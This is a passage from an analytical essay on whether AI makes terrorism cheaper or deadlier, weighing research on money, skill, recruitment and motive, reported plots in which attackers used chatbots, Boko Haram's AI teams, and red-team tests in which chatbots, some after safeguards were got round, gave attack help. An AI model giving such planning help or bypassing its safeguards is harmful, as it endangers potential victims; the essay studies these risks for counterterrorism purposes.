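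Suppose a group has $60,000, 300 days of skilled work and 12 members to use in a year. Each attack takes $5,000, 30 days of skilled work and three members, and each member can take part in only one attack. The group has enough money for twelve attacks and enough skilled work for ten, but only enough members for four. If AI halved the money and skilled work each attack takes, the group could still carry out only four. If AI did the work of one of the three members, it could carry out six.

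Real groups can make up for some shortages, for instance by paying for training. The formula also assumes that the members want to attack, and that motivation may be scarcer than anything else a group needs.

### Money

In *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, Oftedal (2015) used court documents and media reports to study 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. The table shows what their plots cost.

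| Estimated cost | Plots |
|---|---|
| Nothing before the authorities intervened | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100–1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000–10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000–20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, including travel, training, weapons and materials but not the plotters' rent and food. The true costs were probably somewhat higher, because for plots the authorities broke up, Oftedal counted only what the cell had already spent. The cells also benefited from training camps and propaganda that larger organisations had paid for.

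Most cells could raise this kind of money themselves. Members' wages, benefits or savings helped pay for 58 percent of the cells, and almost half had no known outside support. One cell in Birmingham collected more than £13,000, more than most plots cost, on the streets in a charity's name during Ramadan, although it then lost £9,000 trading currencies.

Some cells did lack money. Oftedal found references to shortages in almost a third of cases, although some plotters may have exaggerated their troubles to excuse what they had done. Members of one network couldn't afford to travel to Afghanistan for training. The men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 reportedly lacked the money for anything more powerful than their $400 bomb, which limited the damage but did not prevent the attack.

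About 10 of the 19 self-financed cells carried out an attack, compared with 4 of the 19 that had outside funding. If money were the main obstacle, the cells with outside funding should have carried out more of their plans. The difference is only suggestive, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The self-financed cells also tended to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks, and they had no financial links to known terrorists that might have given them away.

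The sample can't show whether cost holds attackers back, because Oftedal chose the best-documented plots from a list of 123. People who gave up early because they had no money would not be in it. The data also end in 2013, before the Islamic State's main attacks in Europe.

Oftedal's figures also suggest that governments can change how terrorists pay for attacks without stopping them. The share of cells that were entirely self-financed rose from zero before 2002 to 44 percent in 2002–07 and 61 percent in 2008–13. Tighter financial controls after September 11 may have cut off support from abroad and left cells to rely on their own wages, which are harder for investigators to notice. Self-financed cells mostly planned cheaper attacks, so the controls may be another defence that changed the form of violence.

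AI might help attackers who are short of money by replacing a paid expert or assisting with fraud, but the scammers Hughes and colleagues studied did not reliably earn more by using it.

### Skill

Instructions for an attack are not much use to someone who can't carry them out. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) distinguishes techne, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can convey, from mētis, practical know-how gained from experience. Kenney argues that the internet spreads techne well but not mētis, and that this is probably one reason al-Qaida had not made better use of the internet for training.

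Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police and intelligence analysts. The National Institute of Justice's summary of this work, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), contrasts two British cells. In 2007 a group that included medical doctors tried to set off car bombs in London and attack Glasgow airport, but their bombs failed. Less educated men had carried out the 2005 London transport bombings, which killed 56 people, including the bombers.

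This comparison shows that education is no substitute for the right skills, but it is weaker evidence of how people acquire them. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, so formal instruction may explain their success just as well as experience does.

Al-Qaida originally chose two veterans of the war in Bosnia as pilots for the September 11 plot, but they struggled to learn English, rent a flat in California and complete flight training. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in a Western country.

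A chatbot could close part of this gap. Unlike a manual, it can answer questions, rephrase an explanation and respond to problems the user describes. Some of what Kenney calls practical know-how is ordinary local knowledge. The first two hijackers had difficulty with the language and with renting a flat, among other things, and chatbots are good at translating and at explaining how to rent one.

Other parts of an attack require practice or personal contacts. A chatbot can't give someone steady hands or the ability to stay calm when a plan goes wrong. The Madrid bombers got their explosives because one of them knew a drug dealer who knew a former miner, and good advice would not have replaced that relationship. A beginner may also not tell the chatbot about the mistake that matters, or may not be able to recognize when its advice is wrong.

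Practice is slow, and it also risks detection. Kenney describes trainers who let students fire their weapons only on the last day, to avoid attracting attention, which left the students with little experience. Closer police surveillance therefore makes it harder to become competent. AI might reduce the trial and error needed, but police can still detect whatever practice remains.

A lack of skill may not reduce the number of attacks much, because some attacks require almost no skill. The cheapest plots in Oftedal's sample involved knives or other simple weapons. Someone who can't build a bomb can still use a knife, so skill probably affects which attacks people attempt, and how many people they kill, more than whether they attack.

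Kenney's research is also from 2010, when the alternative to a human teacher was a web page or a manual. It explains why terrorists found written instructions disappointing, but we can't infer from it how much practice someone with a modern AI adviser would still need.

### People and secrecy

An attacker who needs help has to find people who are willing and trustworthy. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, point out that few people are willing to become terrorists, even in populations that believe deeply in the cause. Recruiting is also dangerous, because a new member may be careless or talk to the police. Leaders therefore often have to accept members who are lazy, dishonest or disobedient.

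Controlling such people creates evidence. In the late 1990s, al-Qaida's military commander sent a written complaint to an explosives expert who had received 75,000 rupees for his family's plane tickets, spent 40,000 and kept the rest. In 1986, French police found records kept by the Basque group ETA in a chair factory and used them for a series of damaging raids. The next year, the police arrested an ETA leader carrying a chart of the group's structure.

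Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* is about how violent groups manage their members. The dilemma in the title is how closely leaders should supervise them. Close supervision leaves records and messages that governments can find, but without it, members may steal money, attack the wrong target or do nothing.

To see how common the problem is, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups from 1880 onwards. Of these, 57 described serious conflicts between leaders and members, and 25 described supervision that made the group less secure. People who write memoirs are not typical terrorists, and very few of these writers were Islamists. But they may well have left out some of the paperwork because it makes dull reading.

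An AI adviser could therefore help attackers more by replacing accomplices than by saving money. Suppose each member of a four-person cell has a 10 percent chance of exposing the plot, whether by informing, boasting or making a mistake. If these risks are independent, the plot has a 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, chance of staying secret. If a chatbot replaces two of the four, that chance rises to 0.9², or 81 percent.

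But using a chatbot also risks exposure. In this example, the advantage disappears once that risk reaches 19 percent, the combined risk from the two people the chatbot replaced.

AI can replace an accomplice who does research or translation, but not one who drives a car or supplies a weapon. A human accomplice may also keep a wavering attacker committed to the plan, or talk them out of it.

An organised group that replaces a few researchers with AI still has its main management problem, because its leaders depend on the people who carry out the attack. A lone attacker could gain more, because one person might be able to carry out some plans that used to require a small team's knowledge, without having to supervise accomplices or risk being betrayed by them.

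### Motive

All of this assumes that someone wants to attack. In *Where are all the Islamic terrorists?*, Kurzman (2011) counts fewer than 200 Muslim Americans who took part in terrorist plots in the decade after September 11, or less than one in 10,000 of a population of about two million. In his book *The Missing Martyrs*, he writes that Islamist terrorists had recruited fewer than one in 100,000 Muslims worldwide since 2001 (quoted in Religioscope, *Book sociologists seeks to explain the dearth of extremist Muslim terrorism*, 2011). In the same book, he calls recruitment a "bottleneck" for suicide bombing (quoted in The Washington Times, 2011).

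These ratios show only that very few people take part in terrorism. That could be because few want to, or because many want to and something stops them. The ratios don't show what share of sympathisers act, because most of the two million had no sympathy for terrorism.

The second possibility is that the risk of arrest holds attackers back. In Cato Unbound's *Getting the Threat Right* (2012), the terrorism analyst Brian Michael Jenkins suggests that anyone who can weigh the risks may decide to boast online and leave the attacks to others. On this view, there would be more terrorism if the authorities were less effective, because "the intent is there". Cheaper planning would then lead to more attacks mainly if it also made attackers harder to catch.

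Changes over time suggest, though not decisively, that motive is the more important limit. Kurzman reports in *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025* that the number of Muslim Americans linked to violent extremism peaked at 90 in 2015, fell to 24 in 2019 and reached 7 in 2020. Information did not become harder to find on that scale. Terrorism experts whom Kurzman surveyed in 2018 attributed the decline partly to the Islamic State's loss of territory and to less online recruitment. Both would have reduced people's desire to join.

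These counts include people the police arrested before they could attack, so the counts also depend on how hard the police were looking. The 2020 figure may be low partly because of the pandemic. A decline in motive doesn't rule out Jenkins's explanation, since fear of arrest could have been holding back many sympathisers throughout.

Attackers are rare, which is reassuring about the present, but this makes any forecast unreliable and doesn't rule out that AI tools could greatly increase the number of attackers. If one in 10,000 people joins a plot over a decade, a tool that persuaded one more in 10,000 to join would double the number of plotters. No ordinary survey could detect such a small change in advance.

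Those who do act may not stay ineffective. Kurzman writes that more people would have died if the plotters had been more competent, citing the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010.

### New reasons to attack

AI could also increase violence by giving people new grievances, whether or not they use it to plan attacks. Some terrorism scholars argue that lost jobs, automated decisions and data centres' demands on local water and electricity could all have this effect. When an automated system harms someone, it is often unclear which person was responsible. The victim may then direct their anger at the most visible target, such as an executive, a local politician or a building.

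Two incidents in April 2026 fit this description. On April 6, the Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson woke to find that someone had fired 13 shots into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had recently supported a data centre in his district. Four days later, according to a federal complaint, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The man then allegedly walked to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators found online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

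Neither attack required a chatbot. In the entry rule pV − c − qF, easier planning reduces c, the effort an attack takes, while a grievance increases V, the value the attacker places on success. These need different remedies, because stopping chatbots from helping with attacks would not resolve a grievance against data centres, and people with other motives could still use chatbots if that grievance were resolved.

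New targets don't necessarily mean more violence either. Someone already inclined to attack symbols of corporate power might choose a data centre instead of a bank. In 2020, people who believed false claims linking 5G to Covid-19 destroyed about 90 phone masts in Britain. Those attacks show that a new technology can quickly become a target, but we can't say how much of the violence was additional because we don't know what the attackers would otherwise have done.

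Hundreds of millions of people worry about AI, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone because of it. A grievance may be necessary for this kind of violence, but it is clearly not enough. If attacks on AI companies become more common, that alone will not be evidence that AI has made attacks cheaper.

### Which constraints AI loosens

The last column of the table is a judgement based on what AI tools can do, because nobody has measured most of these effects in real attackers.

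| Constraint | Attackers | Evidence that it binds | Does AI loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Lone | Weak: the simplest attacks cost under $100 | Hardly |
| Money | Groups | Some: almost a third of the cells in Oftedal's sample had money trouble | A little |
| Skill | Lone | Good for complex attacks, weak for simple ones | Partly: it can explain but can't replace practice |
| Skill | Groups | Good for complex attacks, from Kenney's case studies | Partly, and less if members can teach each other |
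| People | Lone | Good for attacks that take a team | Yes, if the missing person is an adviser |
| People | Groups | Good: Shapiro and Siegel describe a small pool of willing members | Partly: it can do research but can't carry out the attack |
| Secrecy | Lone | Some: asking for help and practising both bring exposure | Unclear: fewer people know, but an AI company might |
| Secrecy | Groups | Good: supervising members leaves evidence | A little: leaders still have to supervise people |
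| Motive | Lone | Fairly good: very few people act, but fear of arrest may explain part of this | Not by making planning cheaper, though new grievances might |
| Motive | Groups | Fairly good: recruits are scarce and their numbers rise and fall with a group's appeal | Possibly, through propaganda or new grievances |

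## What has AI changed in attacks so far?

Some attackers have used AI for several years, so we can compare these judgements with what has happened. The evidence comes from police and court records of individual plots, interviews with former members of one armed group, and researchers who posed as attackers to see what chatbots would tell them. It shows how attackers have used AI and what help they could get from it. To learn whether AI led to more attacks or more deaths, we would also need to know how many there would have been without it.

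### Plots in which attackers used chatbots

ICCT looked for terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America in which someone used generative AI to prepare for violence, excluding its use for propaganda. It reports at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025 and analyses twelve. Either figure works out to about one plot every two months.

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, has a longer list of more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or other mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The total covers deaths in attacks where AI helped in some way, and many of the victims might have died even without it. For example, if someone who already had a gun and a target used a chatbot to plan the journey, everyone he killed could be counted.

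The cases in the table come from Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), and ICCT.

| Case | What happened | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | A vehicle exploded; only the driver died | Advice on explosives and avoiding the police |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | A 16-year-old stabbed three classmates | Months of work on a manifesto and a plan |
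| New Delhi, November 2025 | A deadly explosion at the Red Fort | Research on bomb-making |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | An 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting | A lawsuit alleges information, guidance and assistance |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack | Police allege use in planning |

Bombs, knives and guns are all old methods. The Pirkkala attacker spent months using a chatbot and then used a knife, which requires no expert advice. The Delhi bombing is the case in the table where information could have mattered most, because bombs are difficult to make and this one killed people. McElroy reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaida-aligned cell used ChatGPT for research beforehand. But a cell with links to a larger movement may have learned from other people, and its use of ChatGPT doesn't show that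 the answers made a difference.

Some examples barely involve planning. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) mentions the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California. He used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire, neither of which would help anyone start a fire.

Other people seem to have wanted encouragement more than information. On Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was available, British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that chatbots can speed up a person's path to violence by validating their grievances, though she saw no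 clear evidence that AI was creating more terrorists. Such encouragement would make an attack seem more worthwhile without making it easier, so it could draw in new attackers even if chatbots refused every question about weapons.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports that known cases of AI use in terrorist plots and attacks became more common that year. Plotters used AI to learn and plan faster, visualise scenarios and get step-by-step guidance, according to a summary of these findings in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

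A rise like this would happen even if AI had no effect on violence. Suppose there are 100 plots each year, and the share that involve chatbots grows from 5 to 40 percent because chatbots have become an everyday tool. The number of AI-assisted plots then rises from 5 to 40, but the total is still 100. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that there would probably be many more attacks that involve AI, but not necessarily many more attacks overall.

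Dass also pointed out that lone attackers used to get this kind of support from people. The Islamic State's "virtual planners" in conflict zones contacted sympathisers on social media and urged them to attack. Some lone attackers now turn to ChatGPT instead. To the extent that AI has replaced these advisers, AI-assisted plots may have existed anyway with human help.

### AI inside Boko Haram

The most detailed account of an organised group's use of AI comes from northeast Nigeria, where the jihadist movement Boko Haram has two rival factions. One of them, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is aligned with the Islamic State. The conflict there has killed about 43,000 people, according to Security Management's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of the two factions and published her findings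 in July 2026. Her later article, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

The former members said AI answered almost any practical question. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the factions used it before attacks to identify captured equipment, fix weapons and improve explosives. They also asked it for tactical advice during operations and afterwards reviewed what had gone wrong.

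Both factions set up AI teams, each with between five and 20 people, according to Security Management. Foreign trainers linked to the Islamic State trained selected commanders and supplied laptops and accounts, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across ISWAP's territory. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send questions to a commander or an AI team. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders restricted access to keep oversight. They seem to have been managing the problem Shapiro describes, since a fighter with his own adviser is harder to supervise. AI therefore improved the group's central planning but did not enable every fighter to plan on his own.

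One episode shows how hard it is to judge how useful the AI advice was. After a defensive trench stopped its assault on a military base, ISWAP consulted AI tools, according to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*. Fighters then trained to jump the trenches on motorcycles, copying a technique from a film. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. If those 26 were everyone who tried, more than two thirds died before the attack began.

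*The handler was the app*, from the commentator Ingram's newsletter, adds that the group went on to take the base. The Decoder and ADF Magazine also describe the episode but do not mention this. Even if the base did fall, the idea came from a film that anyone could have watched. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that one former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", but the men learning to jump still went through a great deal of trial and error.

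The assault also falls outside the economists' definition of terrorism, because it targeted soldiers in a civil war. Much of what Juelich's interviewees described may have helped the group fight the Nigerian army without adding any attacks to a terrorism database.

A change in how the group deployed its fighters could matter more. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and that AI had helped it see that 20 were sometimes enough. With smaller teams, a group short of people could mount more attacks, which would be a scale effect. A force of 1,000 could mount 50 operations at a time with 20 men each, instead of five with 200 each. If 30 percent of the attackers died in both cases, six would die in each operation instead of 60.

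That calculation assumes small units can do everything large ones can, which is unlikely. An army can also discover the advantages of small units without a chatbot. The group might have learned them from heavy losses within a few months, in which case AI only brought the change forward.

Careful interviewing can reduce the weaknesses of recalled testimony but not remove them. People who have left a violent group may play down what they did, exaggerate what the group could do, or credit a new tool for improvements that came from experience. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich interviewed mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were well placed to explain how the AI teams worked, but their accounts probably give too strong an impression of how much AI mattered to the group as a whole. Most of the use they described was in 2024, so we can learn little from it about newer models or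 safeguards.

However, Juelich's evidence goes beyond a few striking stories. She interviewed the 27 people 57 times in total, about twice each, which let her go back over their accounts. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she said that she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and that people rarely talk about this subject. Former members of two rival factions also described similar arrangements. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, told the Washington Examiner that such interviews are imperfect on their own and would be much more valuable alongside intelligence reports and AI companies' records.

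Juelich's study is good evidence that an active terrorist group made AI part of its routine work, but weaker evidence that AI made the group more dangerous. According to HSToday, Juelich neither measures how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor claims that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

### What chatbots tell testers

Several organisations have posed as attackers to see how chatbots respond. Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark in July 2026, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported on a larger round of its tests that October. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which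 investigates federal matters for Congress, gives the results of GAO's tests of four widely used chatbots.

| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN, November–December 2025 | 10 chatbots, 18 scenarios | Practical help in about 75% of responses |
| GAO, spring 2026 | 4 chatbots | All four produced feasible attack plans in under 12 hours |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 models, almost 2,500 single questions | About a third of responses gave usable help; 57% were full refusals |
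| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | More than 130 models, hundreds of requests | Three in five models failed |

These percentages are easy to misread. DW's summary of the July benchmark says that about a third of chatbots might help a terrorist, and ICCT also describes the result as a third of models, but the figure is a third of all responses. The average across responses doesn't show the difference between a model that refuses two questions out of three and one that never refuses.

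The October result depends on a strict pass mark. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. If a model gives such an answer to one request in 200, its chance of failing over 300 independent requests is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 percent. A strict standard makes sense when one answer could do great harm, but the three in five models that failed may still handle most dangerous requests safely.

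Researchers also differ on what counts as help. Tech Against Terrorism counted a response as uplift only if it went beyond what a web search easily finds. CCDH's examples include a chatbot that supplied maps of a high school, which a determined person could probably get elsewhere. In *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, Gizmodo judged the CCDH results limited in scope and statistical rigour. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", and Google said the researchers had tested an older model, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

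The differences between models may matter more than the averages. In the CCDH tests, one chatbot discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses, while two others helped almost every time. An attacker needs only one that helps, and Boko Haram's AI teams used several. Tech Against Terrorism also tested two open-weight models with their safety controls removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If attackers can switch tools easily, one company's safeguards may only lead them to use a less careful company's model.

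Refusals also depend on the method of attack. In the July benchmark, models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those in some other categories, such as edged weapons. This makes refusals a little like a metal detector, which stops some weapons but not others. Someone who can't get help with a bomb may choose a simpler weapon. Bombings could then fall while the total number of attacks stayed the same, and anyone looking only for AI-assisted bombings would conclude that AI had changed nothing.

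GAO's test comes closest to what a persistent attacker would do. Its investigators got around each platform's safeguards, then checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Two plans were for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO notes that none of the information was new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

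But planning is only one stage of an attack. Suppose it takes four weeks, and getting materials, practising and waiting for an opportunity take another 12. If AI cuts the planning to a day, the whole attack takes about 12 weeks instead of 16, or a quarter less time. AI would reduce the total time by a much larger share for attacks that need little besides a plan, but those tend to be simple and need little planning anyway.

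None of these tests measures attacks, because the testers had no intention of carrying one out. To get from a test to a number of attacks, we would need something like this:

additional attacks = people considering an attack × share who ask AI × share who get useful help × share who attack only because of that help

Suppose 1,200 people are considering an attack, half of them ask a chatbot for help, and a third of those get useful help. That makes 200 people. If the help is decisive for 1 percent of them, there are two additional attacks, and if it is decisive for 10 percent, there are 20. The tests give a rough estimate of the share of askers who get useful help, but they can't measure how often that help is decisive, because that depends on the motives and abilities of real people.

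The formula also leaves out people who would have attacked anyway but attack more effectively with AI's help. Testing reveals little about them, since it is hard to know how well someone would have planned without a chatbot.

### Is efficiency a new capability?

In May 2026, three terrorism scholars at Coventry University argued that terrorists use generative AI and will use it more, but that it makes them more efficient rather than giving them new abilities. They thought many of the more alarming predictions rest on imagined scenarios.

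Their view had some historical support. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers in the nineteenth century to social media in the twenty-first, but for attacks they tend to prefer what is cheap, reliable and close at hand. They were using knives and vehicles while leaders warned that they would use weapons of mass destruction or cripple computer networks. The Coventry scholars knew of no destructive cyberattack that anyone could confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

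They also thought that terrorists had been slow to take up AI, perhaps because they worried about surveillance or had little use for it. They cited an observation by Thomas Hegghammer, one of the researchers who compared plots with attacks, that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and had no operational need for it.

Juelich's study, published two months later, contradicts this last point for at least one major jihadist group. Boko Haram had been using AI since 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, and its members described many operational needs. The sceptics had treated a lack of public evidence as a sign that little was happening. But a camp in northeast Nigeria is hard to observe from outside, and evidence of what went on there emerged only when somebody interviewed the people involved. We should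 therefore be cautious about assuming that other groups don't use AI just because nobody has documented it.

The prediction that attack methods would stay familiar has been more accurate. Some of Juelich's interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its known uses of AI involved conventional methods that were already part of the conflict: explosives, drones and raids on bases.

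Jumping a trench on a motorcycle was apparently new to ISWAP, though others had done it before, so whether the group gained a new capability depends on what "new" means. The Coventry scholars were asking whether AI would transform terrorism, so they had reason to look for methods no terrorist could have used before. For the people inside a base, it matters more whether the attackers can now do something they couldn't do last year.

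Juelich's report comes closest to claiming a new capability when it discusses several improvements together. Security Management quotes it as saying that parallel improvements enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". Better recruitment, faster intelligence gathering and more secure communication can each make the others more useful, so their combined effect could be larger than the sum of their separate effects. But the group was also learning about drones from other jihadists, so AI may not have been necessary for the combination.

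Efficiency alone can increase violence. In the earlier example of a group with two kinds of attack, halving the cost of both doubled the number of attacks and deaths without giving the group any new capabilities. The sceptics' argument is a good reason to doubt that AI has created new kinds of attack, but AI could still lead to more attacks of the usual kinds. Subrahmanian expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which is compatible with a substantial increase over several years.

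The Coventry scholars also warned that time spent on hypothetical catastrophes takes time from other counterterrorism work. The warning applies less to Juelich's findings, which are about everyday uses that had already begun. The two sides have fairly similar priorities, since Juelich also thinks public debate has focused too much on exotic weapons and too little on the ordinary help that groups already get from AI.

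### Is there an effect in the totals?

Annual figures so far show no sign that AI has caused a large rise in attacks worldwide. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that terrorism worldwide fell in 2025 to its lowest level in a decade, even though AI-assisted plots became more common that year. Europol's count of attacks in the EU, which includes foiled plots, fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, and completed attacks fell from 34 to 22.

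These figures rule out only a very large effect. If attacks occurred independently and at a steady rate, a yearly count around 45 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √45, or 6.7. The difference between two such years would have a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. AI would therefore have to add roughly 19 attacks, or about 40 percent, before a comparison of two years could reliably distinguish its effect from chance. Real attacks often come in waves, so the true threshold is probably higher. By the same reasoning, the fall from 58 to 45 could easily be chance.

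The worldwide total is also a poor measure of AI's effect, because most attacks take place in countries at war, where a ceasefire or an offensive can change the numbers far more than a few dozen AI-assisted plots. In the West, where those plots have attracted most attention, deaths rose sharply in 2025, but from such a small total that a single attack could account for most of the increase.

Known AI-assisted plots are also a small part of terrorism in Europe. If ICCT's first eleven plots were all among the 45 attacks Europol counted in the EU in 2025, which is very unlikely, they would make up 24 percent of that total. The true share of known cases must be lower, because ICCT's search lasted almost two years and included North America. The number of plotters who used AI without being found out could be much larger.

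Changes in method might be better evidence of AI's effect than the total number of attacks. If AI were giving attackers skills they used to lack, we would expect a shift towards attacks that require skill. But most of the attacks and plots that Europol recorded in 2025 were still simple, which suggests that AI hadn't greatly changed what European attackers could do by then. It could still have helped them choose a target or decide whether to attack. A shift towards bombs could also be hard to see if refusals by AI models were pushing some people back towards knives. The annual figures for 2026, when AI models were considerably more capable, are not yet available.

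Northeast Nigeria seems to show the opposite. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) describes a significant increase in attacks after a period of relative decline, with more than 300 incidents in 2025 and at least 16 military bases overrun by ISWAP. Both numbers come from a June 2025 report. ISWAP's AI training began around 2023, so the timing would fit the theory that AI made the group more effective.

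It would fit other explanations just as well. Samuel's subtitle refers to "the limits of Nigeria's military response", and a weaker defence would make attacks more successful with or without AI. The effect of the Islamic State's help is even harder to separate from that of AI. HSToday reports that AI skills reached the group through the same channels that had long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. If a faction receives training in AI and drones from the same network at about the same time, we can infer very little from its later success about the effect of either.

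### Why AI's share is so hard to isolate

Dube and colleagues could estimate the effect of cheaper guns in Mexico because the guns became easier to get near some American states but not near another. AI's effect is harder to estimate because ChatGPT became available across most of the world at roughly the same time, leaving no obvious group of similar attackers without access to AI. Countries that lack it tend to differ in many other ways that affect violence. Comparing individual plotters who did and didn't use AI wouldn't solve the problem, because those who used it may also have been younger or more determined.

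Investigators also see only part of what attackers do with AI. DW quotes an expert who told the UK parliament that court filings increasingly contain chat logs. Such filings exist mainly where police have identified a suspect and seized a phone or computer, so they leave out people who escape or never get far enough to attract attention. Security agencies also often withhold case details.

The records can also show a rise in AI-assisted plots when there hasn't been one. Suppose 100 people plot attacks each year and 30 of them use AI. If investigators look for chatbot records in 20 percent of cases one year and 80 percent the next, known AI-assisted plots will rise from 6 to 24. Some of the increase in 2025 may have occurred because police learned to check for chatbot use.

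Chat logs may make AI look less useful to attackers than it is. Police are more likely to catch careless people who type their plans into a monitored service than cautious ones who run an open-weight model on their own computer, so the known cases may include too many failed plots. There is also an opposite bias, because completed attacks get thorough investigations and wide publicity, while quietly abandoned plots get neither.

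Researchers could get better evidence from the timing of ISWAP's training. The trainers worked in several places over several years, so some commanders probably learned to use AI before others. If researchers could find out when commanders in each area were trained, they could check whether attacks increased sooner or killed more people where training came first, though they would also need to know what else the trainers taught. AI companies could help because they know when they suspended particular accounts. A drop in a group's activity soon after it lost access would be better evidence than any number of test questions, at least until the group opened new accounts.

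## Would cheaper attacks kill more people?

AI could make terrorism worse without increasing the number of attacks if it made them deadlier. In 2000, Enders and Sandler described a shift towards deadlier transnational attacks after the Cold War. Gaibulloev and Sandler later reported that casualties per attack roughly quadrupled after 2001. Chatbots caused neither change, so another rise in lethality would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

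### Why attacks became deadlier

The attackers' motives may have changed. Religious fundamentalists came to dominate transnational terrorism in these decades, and some of them wanted to kill as many people as possible. Many older nationalist and left-wing groups had worried about losing public sympathy. Better protection of officials and soldiers may also have led attackers to target crowds instead.

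Average lethality also rises when minor attacks disappear. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks a year, of which 80 harm nobody and 20 kill five people each. If it gives up 50 of the harmless attacks, deaths per attack rise from one to two, but total deaths stay at 100. This can't explain the whole rise in the average lethality of transnational terrorism, because total casualties per year also nearly doubled, but it may explain some of it.

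Attacks that hurt someone changed much less. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) studied the attacks with casualties in a database of more than 28,000 domestic and transnational attacks between 1968 and 2006. The typical number of deaths in a fatal attack stayed fairly stable over those 38 years. The most severe attacks came about every 6.9 days in 1977–97 and every 5.3 days in 1998–2006, a small difference given how much the interval varied from year to year. The comparison is rough because the database started to include many more domestic attacks in 1998.

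Attacks on American targets abroad changed more. In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020) found that the share of these attacks that killed someone rose from 23 percent before October 2001 to about 64 percent afterwards. They interpret this as a backlash against counterterrorism. But without Iraq and Afghanistan the rise was 18 percentage points instead of 41, so more than half of it came from two countries where the United States was at war. The wars put American soldiers and contractors within reach of attackers with military weapons, which could have made attacks deadlier regardless of any change in security elsewhere.

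### Does protection provoke deadlier attacks?

Protecting a target could reduce the number of attacks on it but make the remaining ones worse, because attackers might bring a bigger bomb or more gunmen. The criminologists Henda Hsu and David McDowall tested this with data on aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001, counting attacks with at least one confirmed casualty who was not a terrorist. They found that attacks on the protected targets did not become deadlier, according to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017).

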